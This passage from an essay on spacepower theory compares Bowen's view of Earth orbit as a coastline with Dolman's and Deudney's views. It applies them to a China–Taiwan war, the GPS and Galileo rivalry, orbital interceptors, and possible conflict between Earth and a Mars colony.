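Bowen extends the coast from the top of the atmosphere, where Dolman ends it, to about 40,000 km, which takes in nearly all satellites. He treats the space beyond as the open ocean. This puts Dolman's high ground within reach of weapons on Earth. According to E-International Relations' review of *War in Space*, Bowen thinks such weapons are easier and cheaper to develop than space systems. Weapons in orbit would also be hard to replace once used, and an enemy might learn to do without satellites or threaten nuclear retaliation. For Dolman's plan to work, the United States would have to suppress the weapons on Earth repeatedly.

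### Objections to the analogy

John Sheldon, a spacepower theorist whose thesis Bowen uses heavily, rejected the coastal comparison before Bowen took it up. He pointed out that land encloses coastal waters, whereas space surrounds Earth, and that depth, which matters a great deal to ships near a shore, has no meaning in orbit. Bowen accepts these differences but considers them irrelevant because his comparison rests on adjacency, meaning that people on the ground can affect what happens in orbit and satellites can affect what happens on the ground. He adds that Sheldon said a few mismatches do not ruin an analogy.

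That is a good answer, but other differences between orbit and a coast matter more for strategy. Bowen concedes that satellites have no equivalent of the fortified harbour where a weak fleet can shelter. He also concedes that debris from a destroyed satellite spreads around its orbit, where it can damage the property of neutral states and of the attacker. Coastal guns do no comparable damage to the world's shipping. The danger from debris gives states that rely on satellites a reason to prefer jamming to missiles, although it might not restrain a state with few satellites of its own.

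The outer edge of the coast is also uncertain. Bowen says it depends on the range of the weapons, and satellites in geostationary orbit are easier to find than those lower down but harder to hit. A state with only short-range missiles could threaten satellites in low orbit but not the higher ones, unless it could jam them.

Reviewers have mostly accepted Bowen's argument that Earth orbit is a coastline. In Æther's review of *War in Space*, Pattee finds it compelling but criticizes the seventh proposition. He objects that armies need not always spread out, because they can also protect themselves by hiding, shooting down incoming missiles or deterring the attack. He also thinks Bowen should have covered airpower theory as thoroughly as seapower theory. Bowen's thesis does discuss tunnels, camouflage and decoys, and it treats dispersal as a pressure that commanders can resist. This answers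 part of the objection, but it makes the proposition less useful for predicting what an army will do.

### A war over Taiwan

Bowen tests the theory on a war in which China invades Taiwan and the United States comes to the island's aid. Both countries have long-range missiles and aircraft that use satellites to find targets and guide weapons, so both need to spread out their forces. But both must also concentrate them at some point. China has to land an army on the island, and the United States has to bring ships and aircraft close enough to stop it. *Fearing a Space Pearl Harbor* (Bowen 2018) presents part of the research for the book.

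Each side has a reason to attack satellites at the start of a war. American forces would be far from home and depend heavily on satellites, so China, fighting near its own coast, might accept losing its own satellites to blind them. American officials have feared such a "space Pearl Harbor" since a commission under Donald Rumsfeld used the phrase in 2001. The United States could be tempted too, because disabling China's Qu Dian network, which combines satellite communications, command and intelligence, would make Chinese missiles less dangerous to American ships and bases.

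Each side also has a reason to wait. If China wanted its landing to be a surprise, attacking satellites first could reveal the plan. Bowen recalls that Egypt surprised Israel in 1973 partly by attacking without first winning control of the air. China could similarly delay its attack on American satellites until American forces needed them most. The United States might wait until its fleet was approaching Taiwan, when China would need fresh data to aim its anti-ship missiles. Disabling Qu Dian too early would give China time to find a substitute. Waiting would endanger the fleet, though, and Bowen suspects that Western commanders are no longer willing to take such risks.

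A successful first strike might not decide the war. Some satellites would probably survive, and both sides could find other ways to navigate and communicate. Fighters and ships could shoot down some of the missiles that satellites had helped to aim. A side that expected to survive several rounds of missiles might leave its enemy's satellites alone and let the enemy run out of ammunition. China would still have to land its troops and defeat the Taiwanese, whom Bowen says American studies of the war often leave out.

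Many people in the American military expect something more sudden. A Taipei Times columnist (2026) spoke to insiders in Washington and Colorado Springs who agreed that the first shots of the next world war would almost certainly come in space. In *Phase One*, Kenneth Bell, a US Air Force officer, imagines a Chinese planner who tries to disable American satellites within 24 hours at the start of an invasion in 2027. In Asia Times' summary of the scenario (January 2026), China combines missiles with cyber intrusions. The scenario shows how such a campaign might work, but not that China would choose it or that it would succeed. According to *So What?* (2025), an article on Taiwan's military value, China's growing fleet of satellites has made its network harder to destroy, and it remains an open question whether either country can or will attack the other's satellites.

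Bowen concludes that the spread of satellites need not make crises less stable, because a surprise attack is a gamble. The security dilemma would be less dangerous if both governments understood this. But a government could start a war because it wrongly expected a first strike in space to win it, and Bowen himself says that both sides would have a strong incentive to strike early.

### Politics as the cause of war

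Bowen's account of why states fight in space comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who described war as a continuation of politics by other means. In *Spacepower and International Relations*, Bowen writes that there is no such thing as a space war, only war. In his view, states attack satellites to achieve political aims on Earth. He would expect permanent peace on Earth to end the danger of war in space. He calls it a "forlorn hope" that politics in space could stay separate from politics on Earth.

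For the argument over expansion, this implies that neither going into space nor staying home would settle whether humans fight. The inference is limited because Bowen's theory is about how states use space once they are prepared to use force. He says in the 2017 article that explaining their deeper motives is not the job of strategic theory. Weapons also matter even when a war has political origins, because two governments in a dispute may be more likely to fight if each fears losing its satellites in the first hour.

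In *Original Sin* (2022), Bowen supports the political view with history. He argues that space technology was military from the start, and that later cooperation and exploration have hidden this from the public. Engineers in Nazi Germany built the V-2 rocket as a weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union then developed larger rockets to carry nuclear warheads, and each used rockets to launch satellites that could spy on the other country. Bowen also finds military motives in the space programmes of China, France, India, Japan and Britain. Some of these countries were friendly to the United States but did not want to depend on it.

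Jeremy Grunert, in another review for Strategic Studies Quarterly, thinks the idea of an original sin is too simple. President Eisenhower's government proposed limiting the military use of space and inspecting launches, both before and after the first satellite, but the Soviet Union refused. Computing and optics also have close military ties, and Grunert sees no reason to single out space. Pattee adds that China used rockets in battle in the thirteenth century, and that Bowen offers little evidence that the public was unaware of the military side of spaceflight. The Chinese rockets are a weak objection, since the rockets that first reached orbit came from the missile programmes Bowen describes. Eisenhower's proposals are a stronger objection, because they show that at least one government tried to set limits while it was building the weapons.

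Grunert reports that Bowen wants people to recognise the military origins of space technology so that they can pursue political reform and make space safer. These origins do not prove that the technology will always lead to war, and Bowen's argument does not depend on such proof. Deudney uses some of the same history to argue against space settlement.

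## What the two theories imply for war between planets

Dolman and Bowen disagree about what happens when one state tries to dominate Earth orbit, and events since 2002 provide some evidence on that. Neither has endorsed using his theory to draw conclusions about a war between Earth and a settled Mars.

### Does a bid for dominance discourage rivals?

To support his claim that rivals would give up, Dolman cites an example from James Oberg's *Space Power Theory*, which the US Space Command published. Oberg says GPS had "succeeded in forestalling" rival systems for navigation and timing.

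The United States tried to forestall rivals to GPS. As Weeden (2025) recounts in a history of GPS policy, President Clinton's government set out in 1996 to make the system so good that the whole world would use it. Officials also saw a military benefit, because countries with no reason to build their own systems would depend on one that the American military ran and could deny to an enemy.

The attempt failed. Europe had explored joining GPS or creating an international system, and the United States blocked both. The Europeans launched their own programme, Galileo, in 1999, and American efforts to talk them out of it strengthened their resolve. They planned to broadcast Galileo's protected signal on top of a new American military signal, so that the Americans could not jam one without jamming the other. In 2004 they agreed to move their signal. Russia already had its own system, GLONASS,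 and China later built BeiDou. By July 2024 an American advisory board was warning that Galileo and BeiDou offered more advanced services than GPS.

Dolman's example, GPS, therefore now counts against him. The case is especially awkward for him because American allies, who had the least to fear from the United States, built one of the rival systems, Galileo. Dolman can reply that Washington never threatened to shoot Galileo down, whereas the orbital weapons he proposes would give it that power. This is fair, so the history of GPS refutes only the softer part of his claim, that other states would come to see American control as a public good and stop wanting alternatives. But it also gives little support to the fear that rivalry in space leads to war, since the competitors negotiated compatible signals and many phones now use several systems at once.

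Antisatellite weapons have spread with much less cooperation. The Soviet Union tested interceptors in orbit between 1968 and 1982, and the United States destroyed one of its own satellites with an air-launched missile in 1985. China destroyed a satellite in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. American superiority in space did not stop China, India or Russia from developing these weapons, and it may not have caused them to, since each had other reasons. The record fits Bowen's view that states can contest orbit from the ground.

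Missile defence is a closer test, because Dolman's plan includes it. *In Search of Global Security* (McKenna, 2021), which compares Dolman and Deudney, describes how Russia responded after President Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty limiting such defences. President Putin said in 2018 that the two countries had been in an arms race ever since, and that American progress would devalue Russia's nuclear forces. By then Russia was developing new weapons to get past the defences. Putin had an obvious interest in blaming the United States, and Russia would probably have replaced some of its missiles anyway.

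The United States is developing orbital interceptors like those Dolman recommended, as part of President Trump's Golden Dome. The Pentagon planned to award prizes for a ground test, two flight tests and an interception by June 2029, according to the Arms Control Association's *Space Force Seeks Space Interceptor Prototypes* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX, Anduril Among Companies to Win Golden Dome Contracts* (2026) reports that twelve companies won contracts worth up to $3.2 billion. All twelve had passed the first of the four milestones by August, according to Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026). The Pentagon will decide on production only after the companies show that the interceptors work and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that it can afford them in large numbers.

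Scientific American cites an estimate by the analyst Todd Harrison that about 1,900 orbiting interceptors would be needed to keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth, because nearly all the others would be over the wrong part of the planet at any moment. That estimate is for a single missile, and by the same arithmetic, ten missiles launched together from one area would require about 19,000 interceptors. The planned system would not stop a large Russian or Chinese attack, so it falls far short of the control that Dolman wanted.

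China and Russia still oppose it. The Washington Times reports that both are developing nuclear weapons that would travel partway around Earth in orbit, and that the interceptors could also be used against those weapons. Each side can therefore describe its own programme as a response to the other's.

This evidence comes from a period when American control is incomplete. Deudney expects rivals in such a period to disrupt the American system or build their own, and so far the record favours him. Dolman describes the situation once control is complete, and the evidence doesn't show what rivals would do then.

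### From Earth orbit to Mars

The usual fuel-saving route to Mars, a Hohmann transfer, takes about 259 days. The ship flies half of an ellipse around the Sun that touches both planets' orbits. If Earth's distance from the Sun is 1, Mars's average distance is 1.524, and half the ellipse's long axis is the average of the two, 1.262. A full circuit would take 1.262^1.5 years, or 1.418 years, and the trip takes half that time.

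The ship also has to leave at the right time, so that Mars is at the far end of the ellipse when it arrives. Earth goes around the Sun in 365.25 days and Mars in 687, so the right alignment recurs every

1 / (1/365.25 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days.

A crew taking this route would have to wait about 454 days on Mars for the equivalent flight home and be away for about 972 days in all. Faster routes need more fuel.

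These delays would make a surprise invasion very difficult. Observers on the other planet could see a fleet leave almost nine months before it arrived, and they would know years ahead when it was likely to set out. By contrast, weapons can reach satellites in low Earth orbit within minutes. Some attacks on Mars could still come without warning. A cyberattack would take between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive, depending on the planets' positions, and an attacker could hide a bomb in a cargo ship.

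A blockade would be more practical, at least at first. On Dolman's logic, whoever controlled low Earth orbit could cut off a Martian colony without firing on it. Missing one launch window would delay supplies by 780 days. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate that it would take at least a century to build a colony able to feed a million people. Roy expects settlements to go on importing plants, animals and microbes from Earth. A colony that dependent could hardly risk a war with Earth, but it would have a strong motive to end its dependence. The most dangerous time might be just before it succeeded, when Earth was about to lose control of the colony, and Dolman's theory of rising powers would predict trouble then.

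Once the colony could feed itself, control of low Earth orbit would matter much less. The settlers could defend low Mars orbit, and their ships could reach the asteroids without passing near Earth. The route between the planets has no fixed chokepoint like Gibraltar, because it starts from wherever Earth is when the launch window opens. The only bottleneck is the timetable. Ships would tend to leave within a few weeks of each other every 26 months, so a raider would know when to expect them.

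Bowen's coastline analogy is also hard to apply to Mars. He compares Earth orbit to a coastline rather than the open ocean because rivals there share a planet. People on Earth and Mars could reach each other only through space, so by his reasoning an ocean would be a better model for the space between the planets, with a coastline around each. An invading fleet would arrive with only what it had carried and would have to come within range of weapons on the ground. If this extension of Bowen's theory is right, conquering another planet would be extremely hard, and the ideas Dolman borrows from Mahan suit Mars better than they suit low Earth orbit.

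Whitman Cobb, in *Book Reviews*, notes that Bowen also aims his criticism of astrodeterminism at Deudney. Bowen writes that spacepower does not herald "certain doom and destruction from above." This is a reasonable reply about satellites, but Deudney's rival worlds would be new political communities with quarrels of their own. Bowen's belief that wars have political causes would still apply to them, but not his expectation that permanent peace on Earth would bring peace in space.

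### The security dilemma at a distance

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and preparations for the two look alike. If the preparations look alike but defence is easier, states still worry, but each can protect itself without threatening the others as much.

Earth orbit comes close to the worst case. Satellites follow predictable paths and have little protection. McKenna reports that when the United States opposed a Russian and Chinese draft treaty against weapons in space, its lawyers argued that it was hard to tell routine satellite servicing from an attack.

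Distance would help defenders on Mars against an invasion, but weapons would still be hard to tell from tools. A 100-tonne spacecraft moving at a tenth of the speed of light would carry about 4.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> joules, roughly 200 times the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. It could destroy any city, but Roy's warning that a space shuttle at that speed would be a planet killer is exaggerated, because the impact that killed the dinosaurs released thousands of times more energy. Ships within the solar system would be much slower, but the settlers' fragile habitats would be much easier to destroy than a planet.

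In a war between stars, Ćirković expects defenders to have an overwhelming advantage. Invaders could not count on plunder, because the defenders could destroy the resources they came for, and billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources without a fight. Torres's own figures support Ćirković at lower speeds. A ship travelling 20.4 light years at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive about 61 years after the light from its launch, giving a target that saw the launch decades to prepare. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, however, the target would have only about 75 days. Torres also argues convincingly that a government attacking out of fear would not want its neighbour's resources and could destroy its neighbour without conquering it.

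Ćirković doubts that the fear would last. He traces human aggression to natural selection and expects beings that have moved beyond biological evolution to lose that aggression. But even peaceful beings could fall into a security dilemma. His example of minds that run as software, which he uses for another purpose, suggests a better reason for optimism, because minds with copies in many places would have less to fear from a first strike.

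He also objects that Torres's argument implies that preventing war would require suppressing diversity on Earth. If diversity leads to war, then technologies that change people's bodies and minds are dangerous on Earth too, where enemies are much easier to reach. Torres could reply that a common government might keep the peace among very different people on one planet, but could not do so among the stars.

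The philosopher John Danaher, who writes Philosophical Disquisitions, thinks isolation would reduce the risk of war. Colonies that shared no resources and rarely communicated would have little to fight over, and he asks why anyone should care what their neighbours 200 light years away are doing. He also suggests that people who treat every conceivable threat as urgent are the most likely to strike first. Torres's best answer is that people would care if their neighbours' weapons could reach them. Danaher's argument is weaker for Mars than for colonies around other stars, because Earth and Mars would probably trade for generations and quarrel over the terms.

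*Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues similarly that Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight because they hardly interact. It adds that a war would be unlikely to reach every settlement if there were enough of them, especially if some cut off contact with the rest. The essay also quotes Deudney's answer that weapons would be so powerful relative to the small places where people lived that "solar space will be like the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs." He thinks giant lasers could strike across the inner solar system, though not the outer, about as quickly as missiles now cross Earth. A commenter on the essay cites an estimate that lasers would work only to about one light second against a target that can react. Mars is always at least about 180 times that far from Earth.

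Another commenter gives a better reply to the essay, arguing that a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years and that settlements beyond Earth would be fragile. Even if some settlements survived, that would not make war less likely. Dispersal could make wars more frequent but each one less likely to kill everyone.

The historical parallels are loose. In a review of *Dark Skies*, Bayesian Investor complains that Deudney says little about research on the causes of war, and counts about 11 years of war between Britain and its settler colonies in four centuries. Deudney cites the failure to federate the British Empire as a warning, yet Canada, Australia and New Zealand have never gone to war with Britain. But the count leaves out wars between empires over colonies, such as the Seven Years' War, in which the fighting began in North America. If such wars are the better parallel,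 the first war over Mars would be between states on Earth.

### Who could keep order

Torres thinks nobody could keep order in space because help would always arrive too late. This is too pessimistic for Mars. The first British convict fleet took about eight months to reach Australia, and no message could travel faster than a ship, yet Britain governed the colony. It had lost its American colonies, though they were much closer. Distance would therefore matter less than whether the settlers accepted a government on Earth, and what that government could do if they refused.

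Dolman relies on a hegemon to prevent war. His three steps would give the United States control of low Earth orbit but would put no forces at Mars. It could station troops there, though troops who lived among the settlers for years might side with them.

Deudney would rely on treaties, backed by inspection and joint projects. In *Critical astropolitics*, Havercroft and Duvall contrast the republican order he hopes for with the domination in Dolman's theory. According to McKenna, they suspect that Deudney's order would leave the United States as dominant as before.

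McKenna is more sympathetic to American dominance than they are. He thinks that dominance, once established, could make the world much safer and spread democracy. He objects to Dolman mainly because nuclear-armed rivals would resist, so the attempt could bring the world to the brink of war. He also doubts that the United States could shoot down other countries' missiles without taking sides.

He objects to Deudney's programme on four grounds. It would restrict new weapons while developing asteroid deflection methods that could themselves be used as weapons. Some new weapons might spare civilians by replacing cruder ones. Nuclear abolition looks remote, because the United States alone was expected to spend $1.7 trillion on modernising its arsenal over three decades. And people will probably always invent new weapons. The asteroid objection is the most serious, because no agreement could guarantee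 that a partner would not misuse what it learned. Deudney can answer that a joint project with inspections would still be safer than several national ones.

McKenna also thinks both authors overstate the role of rivalry in the origins of the Outer Space Treaty. President Eisenhower proposed several of its main principles in 1960. In September 1963 President Kennedy suggested a joint expedition to the Moon, and that November he told NASA to plan for cooperation. Some of this was good publicity, as Dolman would say, but Kennedy's instruction to NASA is harder to explain that way.

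McKenna proposes a United Nations space agency with a peacekeeping Space Guard. The idea of the agency goes back to *World Peace through World Law*, in which Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed in 1962 that a UN body with its own rockets should license all spacecraft. The Guard's role would range from protecting shared projects such as the International Space Station to occupying the Moon's poles and the Lagrange points before any national force could monopolise them. The larger role borrows Dolman's idea of seizing key positions early but gives the job to the UN.

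The larger version of the Guard would need the consent of the states it was meant to restrain, and the United States, Russia and China can each veto action by the Security Council. Dolman describes a discouraging precedent in which the superpowers' rivalry kept the UN's permanent committee on outer space from meeting for two years after the General Assembly created it in December 1959. A Guard that only protected the space station and early-warning satellites would have a better chance.

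McKenna does not extend his plan to Mars. A Guard there would need ships and bases near the settlers, who might see it as Earth's army unless they shared in its command. Sharing command would be a step towards the federation that Deudney considers impractical. Governments might find it easier to agree on the terms before anyone lives on Mars, while every prospective settler still needs permission to launch from Earth.
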